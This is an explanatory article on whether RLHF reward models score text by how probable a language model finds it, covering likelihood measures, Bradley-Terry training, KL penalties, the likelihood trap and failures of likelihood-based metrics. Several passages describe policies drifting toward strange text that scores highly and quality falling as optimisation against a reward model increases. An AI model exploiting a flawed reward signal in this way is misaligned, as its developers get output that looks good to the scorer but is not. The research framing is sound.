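# Do reward models favour text that language models find likely? Reward scores and the likelihood trap

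## Two scores from one network: likelihood and reward

A reward model is a language model retrained to grade text instead of writing it. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a single number, which should be higher for answers people prefer. Chatbot developers use these numbers to choose among candidate answers and to train the chatbot itself through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

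Before the retraining, the same network estimated how probable a piece of text is. Its reward scores may still partly reflect those estimates, in which case reward models might favour an answer simply because a language model finds it likely. That would be a defect, since the most likely text is often bland or repetitive, a finding that researchers call the likelihood trap. Testing for this requires defining "likely" carefully, because text can be likely in more than one sense.

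### How a language model scores a text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for general readers, point out that the model's output is this list of probabilities, and that picking the next word from it is a separate step. They add that models never assign a probability of exactly zero. So every text, however odd, gets some probability.

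To score a finished answer, one walks through it from left to right. At each position one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and then multiplies all these probabilities together. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the same product as the standard definition of a text's probability. Products of many small numbers soon become too small to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the $T$ tokens of the answer $y$, the log-probability is

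$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

It never rises above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean log-probability, and perplexity is a transformation of that mean:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{T} \log p(y \mid x), \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp(-\text{mean}).$$

Serrano and colleagues interpret perplexity as an average "branch factor", roughly the number of plausible next words at each step. Its lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when a model assigns every token probability 1. Low perplexity is equivalent to high mean log-probability.

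Likelihood reflects common knowledge as well as fluency. Serrano and colleagues note that a model needs to have learned the year 1776 to predict how a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence will end. Likelihood also reflects how common the tokens are. *Best-First Beam Search* (2020), a paper on search methods for text generation, mentions neural models' inherent preference for frequent tokens.

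The sum and the mean can disagree about which of two answers is likelier. Suppose that answer A has two tokens and answer B has six:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.6, six times |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Log-probability (sum) | −1.61 | −3.06 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Perplexity | 2.24 | 1.67 |

A is the likelier answer by the sum, but B is likelier by the mean. Every token of B is easier to predict than any token of A. B has the lower sum only because it has more tokens, and each token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below 1. Machine translation researchers met this problem early. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains that as search procedures got better at finding high-probability sentences, the sentences they returned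 got shorter. Dividing the sum by length became the usual remedy.

Averaging is an imperfect remedy. Measurements in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) show that log-probabilities rise steadily over a response, because the model's predictions become more confident with more context. Long responses therefore tend to have a higher mean log-probability, even though their sum is lower. The unit of length also matters. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of very small models on multiple-choice tests, dividing by the number of characters often ranked the candidate answers better than the ordinary average did, but ranked them worse for some of the trained models. Because these measures can disagree, a claim that a score "follows likelihood" is incomplete without the kind of likelihood used.

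### From language model to reward model

At each position in a text, the last layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point. A linear layer called the language modelling head then turns the hidden state into next-token probabilities. To make a reward model, engineers replace this head with a much smaller one that turns the hidden state into a single number. The network beneath the head is called the backbone.

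OpenAI used this recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the resulting score as

$$r(x, y) = w^{\top} h(x, y),$$

where $h(x, y)$ is the last hidden state for the prompt and answer together, and $w$ holds one weight for each number in it. The weights start out random, so the first scores are arbitrary. Whatever meaning the score ends up with, it acquires in training.

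The backbone has often been trained further after its pretraining on general text, so it is no longer a base model. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers and built the reward model from the result. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a finished chat model. A reward score could therefore correlate with the base model's likelihoods, the backbone's, or neither, and these are separate findings.

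Developers also differ in how much of the backbone they change. *CRISP* (2026) updates every weight of two Qwen3 models along with the new head. *OR Else* (2026) freezes the backbone, a small Llama model, and trains only a head of about one million parameters. With a frozen backbone, the score can depend only on information already in the language model's hidden states.

### What the training asks for

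The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or another AI model) preferred. OpenAI's labellers each ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. To connect scores with choices, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at

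$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choice the labeller really made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

When the two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, its predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model most for pairs it ranks wrongly and hardly at all for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

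The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. Adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, which is why OpenAI could shift its scores after training so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero. Since both answers in a pair share a prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the loss unchanged. It therefore makes sense to compare rewards with likelihoods among answers to a single prompt, but a correlation pooled over many prompts mixes in differences in reward level between prompts, which the training never fixed.

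The loss does not include the likelihood of either answer. Its logarithm applies to the probability of a person's choice, not of a text. Lambert reports that most reward models train on this loss alone, without a regularisation term. An early exception was a set of models that checked solutions to school mathematics problems. They kept training on next-token prediction while they learned to grade, but this did not become the default.

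The architecture does not build likelihood into the score either. A text's log-probability is a sum over every position in the answer, while the reward is computed only from the final position. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other positions. The final hidden state may well contain some information about how predictable the answer was, because later positions can draw on earlier ones, but the design does not require it to track the total log-probability.

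Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of training produce different graders. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, training small models to raise the likelihood of correct answers somewhat improved their ranking of candidates, but they still ranked much worse than models trained directly on correct and incorrect candidates. The task was multiple choice, with one right answer, so the result applies only loosely to matters of taste.

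If reward scores do track likelihood, the relation must have another source. It could come from the labels, since people may like predictable text, or from the backbone, since its features come from next-token prediction. It could also appear because both scores depend on a third property, most obviously length. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, labellers edited summaries to improve them. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. The scores of a reward model that favours length in this way would tend to correlate negatively with the sum of token log-probabilities and positively with their mean, even if predictability played no part in the scores.

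Agreement between scorers also has a realistic ceiling below 100%. A common measure is the agreement rate, the share of answer pairs on which two scorers pick the same winner, which would be 50% by chance. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. An agreement rate of 60% between reward and likelihood would look less modest beside these figures than beside a maximum of 100%.

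### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The chatbot's weights don't change. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect which answer is chosen, as long as their order stays the same.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot being trained, called the policy, writes answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts its probabilities towards answers that scored well. Without a constraint, the policy can drift towards strange text that happens to score highly, so developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. To calculate the penalty for an answer, they take the log-probability that the policy gives it, subtract the log-probability that a fixed reference model gives it, and multiply the difference by a weight, β. The reference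 model is usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the difference equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those that the reward model saw in training. Lambert describes the penalty as still standard in most RLHF systems as of 2026.

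Likelihood therefore enters RLHF explicitly, through the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from adopting answers to which the reference model assigns low probability, regardless of their reward scores. In the exact solution to this trade-off, the reference model's probability appears as a factor. A chatbot could come out of training favouring likely text even if its reward model did not, so a finished chatbot's style is weak evidence of what its reward model favours.

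KL divergence also measures how strongly a developer has optimised against a reward model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for the best of 4 answers and 6.6 for the best of 2,048. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, and finds that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, likewise treat KL divergence as a budget and note that true quality can level off or fall beyond a certain point. The harm from a slight bias in the score might therefore be small at first and become considerable as optimisation increases.

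### The argument in three premises

Researchers already set the two scores side by side. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar the answers of different language models are, compares both perplexity and reward scores with human ratings of the same answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) raises the question of how reward scores relate to log-probabilities, offers a first qualitative look, and leaves the full analysis to future research. The suspicion that reward models fall into the likelihood trap goes further than either, and it rests on three premises:

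1. Reward scores follow likelihood: of two answers to the same prompt, the one that a language model finds more probable tends to get the higher reward.
2. Very likely text is poor text: beyond some point, a further rise in probability brings generic or repetitive writing.
3. Reward models prefer such text for the same reason that likelihood-based metrics do, namely that the score reflects how probable the network finds the text.

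If all three premises hold, reward models favour generic and repetitive answers, and a chatbot trained against these models will drift towards writing them. A correlation among ordinary answers would not be enough to show this, because the second premise is about the extreme end of the likelihood scale, where few ordinary answers lie.

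## Why the most likely text is often poor text

Language models generally give fluent, sensible text a higher probability than gibberish. But researchers who searched for the most probable text repeatedly found bad writing. The likelihood trap is the combined pattern, in which human ratings of continuations of a prompt rise with log-probability up to some point and then fall.

### Ratings that rise and then fall

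Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, were the first to measure how text quality varies with likelihood across the whole range. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, the first 20 words of a news article and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. They selected 100 of many such continuations to cover a wide range of log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Because all continuations had the same length, the sum and the mean of the token log-probabilities rank them identically, and length cannot explain the result.

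Average ratings rose until the log-probability reached −58.09 and fell after that. Over 30 tokens, that is a mean of −1.94 per token, or a perplexity of about 6.9. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation about the team's players had a log-probability of −74, while one that soon copied the prompt word for word had −14. For another prompt, a string of garbled names had −229.

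The exact position of the turn is uncertain because the curve rests on 20 points, each an average over five sentences, and raters agreed only weakly in a follow-up test (a kappa of about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The position also seems to depend on the prompt. Overall, less than 0.5% of GPT-2's probability lay above the turn, but for some prompts nearly half of the samples did. On most prompts, a scorer that followed likelihood would therefore tend to rank better samples higher among ordinary GPT-2 output. It would go wrong mainly when a search or an optimiser pushed towards the most likely text.

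Zhang and colleagues also compared continuations with equal log-probabilities. Some came from plain sampling, which draws each token in proportion to its probability, and others from sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the more likely tokens at each step. Raters clearly preferred the low-temperature text. Equally likely texts can therefore differ in quality, even well away from extremely high or low likelihoods.

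The study did not look into causes. Text with very high likelihood can be generic, repetitive or empty, and each failure has its own explanation.

### Generic answers

Early neural chatbots had a habit of answering "I don't know". Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a dialogue model on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles and listed the replies with the highest mean log-probability:

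| Question | Top reply | Mean log-probability | A more specific reply | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. | −0.86 | I'm talking to you. | −1.10 |
| What is your name? | I don't know. | −0.91 | My name is Robert. | −1.55 |
| How old are you? | I don't know. | −0.79 | Twenty-five. | −1.64 |

Zhang and colleagues remark that people often say "I don't know" with good reason, but that a chatbot that says it at every turn is a poor conversation partner. The reply is fluent, but it gives the user no useful information.

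Dialogue models favour dull replies partly because these are common in the training data, where 0.45% of sentences contained the phrase "I don't know". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a later thesis on dialogue systems, adds that dull replies are all dull in a similar way, while interesting replies differ from one another. Suppose that 90% of people answer a question about their name by giving it, spread evenly over 100 names, and that 5% say "I don't know". Each name then has a probability of 0.9%, so "I don't know" is the most likely single reply even though only 5% of people give it.

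Li and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the reply's prior probability, meaning its probability when the model has not seen the question. With $x$ for the question and $y$ for the reply, their score is

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. At $\lambda = 1$ the score is the pointwise mutual information of question and reply, which measures how much the question raised the reply's probability. Say the name question raises "I don't know" from 1% to 2%, and "My name is John" from 0.01% to 0.4%. The first reply is still five times as likely, but its probability only doubled, while that of the second grew 40-fold. The corrected score picks the second.

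On film dialogue, the correction raised the share of distinct word pairs in the replies almost fivefold, from 0.0136 to 0.066, and the replies also overlapped more with the real replies. But subtracting $\log p(y)$ penalises fluent replies along with generic ones, so the system began to choose ungrammatical sentences. The team solved this by applying the penalty only to the first few words of each reply.

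The same formula splits likelihood into two parts:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

The first term reflects how common the reply is in general, including whether it is grammatical, and the second reflects how well the reply fits the question. A reward score could correlate with the total because it tracks fit, as it should. The score would favour generic answers only if it increased with the first term.

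### Repetition

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used several methods to generate continuations of web page openings with GPT-2, then compared them with the human originals. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most likely ones, which usually finds a more probable text overall. Nucleus sampling, which the team introduced, draws each token at random from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, 95% in this study. The team counted a text as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row.

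| Source of text | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The two methods that search for high-probability text produced output with a perplexity near 1.5, so each next token was highly predictable to GPT-2. Human writing is much less predictable. It rarely stays probable for several words in a row before a less likely, more informative word appears. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that this pattern is inherent to communication, because people avoid stating the obvious.

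Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, pasted the same sentence into a model's context up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token. Take the text "I love oranges. I love". Because "oranges" followed "I love" earlier in the context, copying it is a safe guess, and it becomes more probable than it was the first time. With one earlier copy in the context, over 90% of token probabilities went up, and they kept rising with each further copy until they levelled off. The effect appeared even for strings of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the sentences that greedy decoding and beam search produce.

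Repetition can greatly increase a text's likelihood. For example, suppose each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.2 the first time and 0.95 in every later copy. Ten copies make 100 tokens with a total log-probability of about −21 and a perplexity of 1.23. A text of 100 tokens without repetition, each with a probability of 0.2, has a total of −161 and a perplexity of 5. The repeated text has both a higher total and a higher mean log-probability, so dividing by length doesn't solve the problem, and a metric based on either can give a text a higher score for repeating itself.

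Researchers disagree about the root cause of repetition. Xu and colleagues describe copying as a shortcut that models learn because names and set phrases recur in real documents, although whole sentences almost never repeat back to back (0.02% of the time in their Wikipedia corpus). Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the training objective, which they think gives too much probability to repeats and frequent words. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reviews these and other accounts and traces the problem mainly to repetition in the training data.

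Xu and colleagues and Welleck and colleagues both made their models less repetitive by adding a training penalty on repeats, and neither found that ordinary prediction got worse. A network can evidently unlearn the link between repetition and high probability. Training on human labels could also remove this link, so a backbone's high probability for repetitive text is weak evidence that a reward model built from it will favour such text.

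### Empty text

The most extreme case comes from machine translation. Ordinary search methods examine only a small part of the possible outputs, so nobody knew what the most probable translation was. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute it exactly. Each added token lowers the log-probability, so their search can abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far.

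In one translation model, the most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. Beam search had returned sensible translations only because it failed to find the most probable ones. When exact search was used instead, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 to 2.1. In a stronger model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of the sentences.

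An empty translation consists of a single token, which marks the end of the text. Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 1 in 1,000, or a log-probability of −6.9. A good 20-token translation with a mean log-probability of −0.5 per token has a total of −10, so the empty translation has the higher total even though its mean is much lower (−6.9 against −0.5). The failure therefore comes from ranking translations by their summed log-probability. When Stahlberg and Byrne divided the sum by length, exact search returned translations of about the right length, though on the sentences they could test these scored slightly below the best beam search result (36.4 against 37.0).

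The most likely text can be poor even under a perfect model, as Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet*. For example, a scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ equally good possible abstracts, while a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten equally common faulty outputs instead, such as an empty field. Each good abstract then has a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$, and each faulty output has a probability of $\varepsilon/10$. A faulty output is then more likely than any good abstract if $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. One error in a trillion examples is more than enough, even though someone sampling from the model would almost never see a faulty output. If there were only 20 good abstracts, the errors would have to make up more than a third of the data.

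If the argument is right, open-ended requests should be affected most, and the team's measurements fit this. The team computed the exact most probable answers of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, to 1,000 instructions. The answer was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, and most of the rest were factual questions with a single right answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on instructions, the most probable answer was empty for only 16% and 7.7% respectively, mainly on open-ended questions.

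Yoshida and colleagues also found that very likely text can be good. When they fixed the output length, the most likely outputs of a translation model and a story model were nearly always fluent and relevant, as long as there was room for a full sentence. They could test this only up to 12 tokens, which leaves little room for loops. Still, the result means that the second premise should be narrowed to say that very likely text tends to be poor where many different answers would be good. For a sum or a date, the most likely answer may well be the right one.

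### The most probable text and a typical text

A biased coin shows how the most probable outcome can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is 13%. The number of tails will be between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time, so an observer who saw 100 heads would suspect that the coin had a different bias.

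In information theory, the information content of an outcome is its negative log-probability, and the entropy of a source is the average information content of its outcomes. The normal sequences have an information content close to the entropy. For the 100 flips, the entropy is 32.5, using natural logarithms. A sequence with ten tails also has an information content of 32.5, while 100 heads has only 10.5.

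Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to writing in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. Their expected information hypothesis is that text people perceive as human-like has an information content close to the entropy of natural language. Text with much less information is boring, and text with much more is hard to follow. The hypothesis would explain why quality ratings rise with likelihood up to a particular point and then fall.

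To test this, the researchers generated stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with BART, another language model of that period, using methods from greedy decoding to plain sampling. Five people rated each of more than 3,000 texts. For every prompt, the researchers drew 100 samples from the model to estimate its entropy and the standard deviation around it. They then checked how many of the human-written texts and the three best-rated machine texts had an information content within one standard deviation of the entropy. The share was higher than for random samples from the model, and the difference was statistically significant. Stories within this range also had higher average ratings than stories outside it (p < 0.001). The worst-rated texts tended to have too little information, and the pattern held after dividing by length.

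The support is limited. Plain samples from a model match its entropy on average, by definition, yet they received the lowest ratings in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so being near the entropy is not enough to make a text good. One reason is that the model's entropy is only a proxy for that of human language. In the GPT-2 comparison above, plain samples had a perplexity of 22.73 and human text 12.38, so the two can differ widely. The analogy with the coin is also loose, as Meister and colleagues acknowledge. The theorems about typical sequences assume a source whose statistics stay the same over time, which is not true of language models.

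### What newer models show

Most of these measurements come from GPT-2 and its contemporaries. Today's models are far more capable, but they still assign high probability to repeated text. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated sentences up to 200 times in the context of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. By the end, the median probability of the next repeated token ranged from about 99.8% to almost exactly 100% across the models.

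How often models fall into loops depends on the task. With its developers' recommended sampling settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of prose-writing tasks but 21% of tasks that asked for structured output, such as tables or lists. For Llama-3.1-8B, also with recommended settings, the rates were 7% and 16%. Common sampling methods make a loop harder to escape because they discard the improbable tokens that would break it. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that large reasoning models also loop, and that the loops tend to start when the reasoning reaches an impasse. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes repetition and dull vocabulary as frequent failures in open-ended writing.

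People also choose less predictable words than common sampling methods allow. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models. A sampler that kept only the ten most probable tokens at each step could not have produced 18% of the tokens that the writers chose. One that kept the top 50 could not have produced 8%. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 models, the excluded tokens came disproportionately from content words such as nouns and verbs.

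In the same study, text from beam search received an average human quality rating of 2.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, the lowest of any method, while human text received 3.26. These averages are more informative about the likelihood trap than the correlation between quality ratings and "machine probability", which was close to zero across 300 texts (Spearman rank correlation of 0.097, p = 0.092). Machine probability is a classifier's estimate of the chance that a machine wrote the text, based on the text's mean log-probability and the variety of its word sequences. It is not the probability that a language model gives the text. The classifier gave high scores to both a looping passage from Llama 3.1 (1.00) and a garbled one from Qwen 2 (0.88), although these are opposite kinds of failure. A rank correlation would also miss a relation that rises and then falls.

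## Likelihood used directly as a quality score

Between about 2021 and 2023, researchers built several automatic quality metrics directly from likelihood. Scores from these metrics follow likelihood by definition, so the metrics show how a reward model would behave if it graded text by its probability. They worked well on the ordinary output of translation and summarisation systems, but researchers found failures when they tested the metrics on unusual text.

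### BARTScore

Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, rated a text by how easily a language model could have produced it. Their model, BART, reads an input text in full and then writes an output one token at a time. The score of an output $y$ with $m$ tokens, given an input $x$, is

$$\text{BARTScore}(x \to y) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\omega_t$ is the weight of token $t$. The team tried ignoring very common words and giving rare words more weight, but neither beat equal weights. With each weight set to $1/m$, the score is the mean log-probability, which is how *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes it out.

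The choice of input and output determines what the score measures. A reference here is a text that a person wrote for the same task, such as a summary of the same article.

| Direction | Probability that BART calculates | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Source → output | The output, given the source document | Factual accuracy, fluency, coherence |
| Reference → output | The output, given the reference | Whether the output contains only what it should |
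| Output → reference | The reference, given the output | Whether the output covers everything it should |

For translation, Yuan and colleagues averaged the last two. Unlike the other directions, output → reference doesn't use the probability of the text being evaluated, so a bland summary doesn't score higher for being easy to predict.

The team compared the scores with human ratings on 16 datasets, and BARTScore beat the leading metrics in 16 of 22 tests. The table gives average rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. The translation results use Kendall correlations and the rest use Spearman, so only numbers within a column are comparable.

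| Metric | Translation | Summarisation | Describing data in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU or ROUGE-1) | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.156 |
| BERTScore (similarity of hidden states) | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| BARTScore, plain | 0.281 | 0.465 | 0.190 |
| BARTScore, best variant | 0.337 | 0.518 | 0.270 |
| COMET (trained on human ratings) | 0.339 | – | – |

The best BARTScore variants used a BART model further trained on summaries or paraphrases, and added short linking phrases to the text. In translation they nearly matched COMET, even though BARTScore needs no human ratings. The summarisation average somewhat overstates how well the method works, because one of its datasets covers only seven systems of clearly different quality. Plain BARTScore reached correlations above 0.6 on that dataset, but 0.25 to 0.32 on SummEval, which is more typical.

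Likelihood also helped to detect factual errors. In a test with 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, BARTScore, using a BART model trained on summarisation, gave the correct sentence the higher score 83.6% of the time, while people chose correctly 83.9% of the time. A likelihood score can evidently reflect how well a text fits its source. The result did not hold on every dataset. On one-sentence summaries from the XSUM dataset, the correlation between BARTScore and human judgements of accuracy was only 0.184.

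### GPTScore

Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, applied the same idea to larger models and added an instruction that names the quality to be measured. Let $h$ be the text under evaluation, $d$ a description of the task, $a$ a definition of the quality and $S$ the source or reference. A template $T$ combines the last three into a prompt, and the score is

$$\text{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}, T(d, a, S)),$$

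again with equal weights. To score a summary for fluency, the prompt asks the model to "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text", followed by the article. The evaluator then looks up the probability of each token of the existing summary. The model does not write anything or give a rating. The method relies on fluent summaries becoming more probable, relative to clumsy ones, once the prompt asks for fluency. A different instruction changes the probabilities of the same tokens, and so the score.

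Fu and colleagues tested 19 models, with 80 million to 175 billion parameters, on 37 datasets and 22 qualities. For summaries, the average correlations with human ratings were:

| Quality | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.380 | 0.402 |
| Consistency | 0.404 | 0.414 |
| Fluency | 0.358 | 0.372 |
| Relevance | 0.313 | 0.322 |
| Coverage of the reference's content | 0.374 | 0.398 |

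An instruction naming the quality raised the correlation by only about 0.01 to 0.02, so most of the agreement with human raters was already there without it. Adding worked examples to the prompt sometimes helped more. For the fluency of translations, the average correlation was 0.102 without an instruction, 0.111 with one, and 0.160 with an instruction and examples.

In dialogue, the results depended heavily on the model. Raters judged whole conversations on ten qualities, such as depth, diversity and coherence. The likelihoods of text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3, had an average correlation of 0.543 with these ratings. The average was 0.135 for text-davinci-003, a model of the same size that OpenAI tuned on human feedback. On summaries, the newer model did better. Tuning on human feedback evidently changes what a model's likelihoods measure, so a chat model's likelihoods are a poor substitute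 for those of a base model.

Versions of BARTScore trained on summaries had slightly negative average correlations on the same conversations (−0.085 and −0.140). This fits the expectation that likelihood is a worse guide to quality where many different replies would be good. But it is weak evidence, because training on news summaries may have left these models unsuited to dialogue.

Both metrics have mostly fallen out of use. Evaluators now more often ask a language model for a rating or train a model on human judgements. *AutoMetrics* (2025), for example, has a language model write a scoring guide that describes what each rating from 1 to 5 means. Neither approach includes the text's probability in the definition of the score.

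### Damaged text with better scores

Correlations on ordinary output are weak evidence about extreme cases. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore damages good human-written text in a known way and checks whether the scores get worse.

In their repetition test, they appended the last four tokens of each text to its end 10, 20 or 30 times. They tested BARTScore, GPT-2 perplexity and a perplexity based on RoBERTa, a masked language model, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. The RoBERTa metric hides each token in turn, records the probability the model gives the correct token, and averages the logarithms as in ordinary perplexity.

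| Metric | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity (lower is better) | 21.81 | 15.48 | 10.70 | 8.08 |
| Masked-model perplexity (lower is better) | 2.64 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| BARTScore, source → output (higher is better) | −1.38 | −1.49 | −1.22 | −1.09 |
| BARTScore, reference → output (higher is better) | −2.72 | −2.12 | −1.68 | −1.45 |
| BARTScore, output → reference (higher is better) | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 |

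The perplexities are for Wikipedia paragraphs, and the BARTScore figures are for news summaries, scored by a BART model trained on summaries. Both perplexities improved with every batch of copies. The source → output score got worse at first, but by 20 copies it was better than the undamaged summary's score.

The probabilities of individual tokens explain the pattern. One Wikipedia paragraph ended with "hard to miss." GPT-2 gave the first copy of this phrase a slightly higher probability than the original, and the probability kept rising with further copies. The paragraphs had about 250 tokens, and 30 copies add another 120. If GPT-2 predicted all the added tokens with certainty, the total log-probability would stay the same while the number of tokens grew by almost half. By this rough calculation, perplexity would fall from 21.8 to about 8.0, close to the 8.08 that He and colleagues measured.

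A score based on the sum would still have ranked the original first, though by a very small margin. But the sum penalises length itself. He and colleagues also submitted the entire news article as its own summary. This copy scored far better than the human summary by the mean (−0.37 against −1.38) and worse by the sum (−166 against −83), but only because it was longer.

The output → reference score hardly changed with repetition. Here the repeated words appear only in the input, and BART calculates the probability of the undamaged reference. A good metric should have lowered the score, but the contrast with the other direction suggests that the error comes from the probability of the repeated tokens themselves. With a version of BART given extra training on paraphrases, the output → reference score rose slightly, from −3.75 to −3.69.

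Another metric in the study, BLEURT, resembles a reward model more closely. It is a pretrained language model with an added scoring layer, trained on human ratings. On translations with 10 appended copies, its score fell from 0.716 to 0.666, while the summary-trained BARTScore's rose from −2.17 to −1.89. A scorer built from a language model can therefore penalise repetition that a likelihood metric rewards. With 30 copies, however, BLEURT's score partly recovered, to 0.689. Unlike a reward model, BLEURT also compares each translation with a human reference.

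Some nonsense also scored better than human writing. He and colleagues collected the most frequent four-word sequences in Wikipedia text and joined them at random, producing passages such as "as part of the top of the on the billboard hot". Strings of the 50 most frequent sequences had a GPT-2 perplexity of 11.6, compared with 25.6 for the human paragraphs in this test. Within each sequence, the last word was easy to predict from the words just before it, and this outweighed the lack of overall meaning. This method did not work in translation or summarisation. He and colleagues suspect that the random strings fitted the source or reference too poorly, so a metric that conditions on other text has some protection against fluent nonsense.

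### Higher scores for a model's own text

Each language model assigns its own likelihood to a text. On average, a model assigns its own random samples a log-probability at least as high as any other model does. A likelihood metric based on one model may therefore overrate that model's text.

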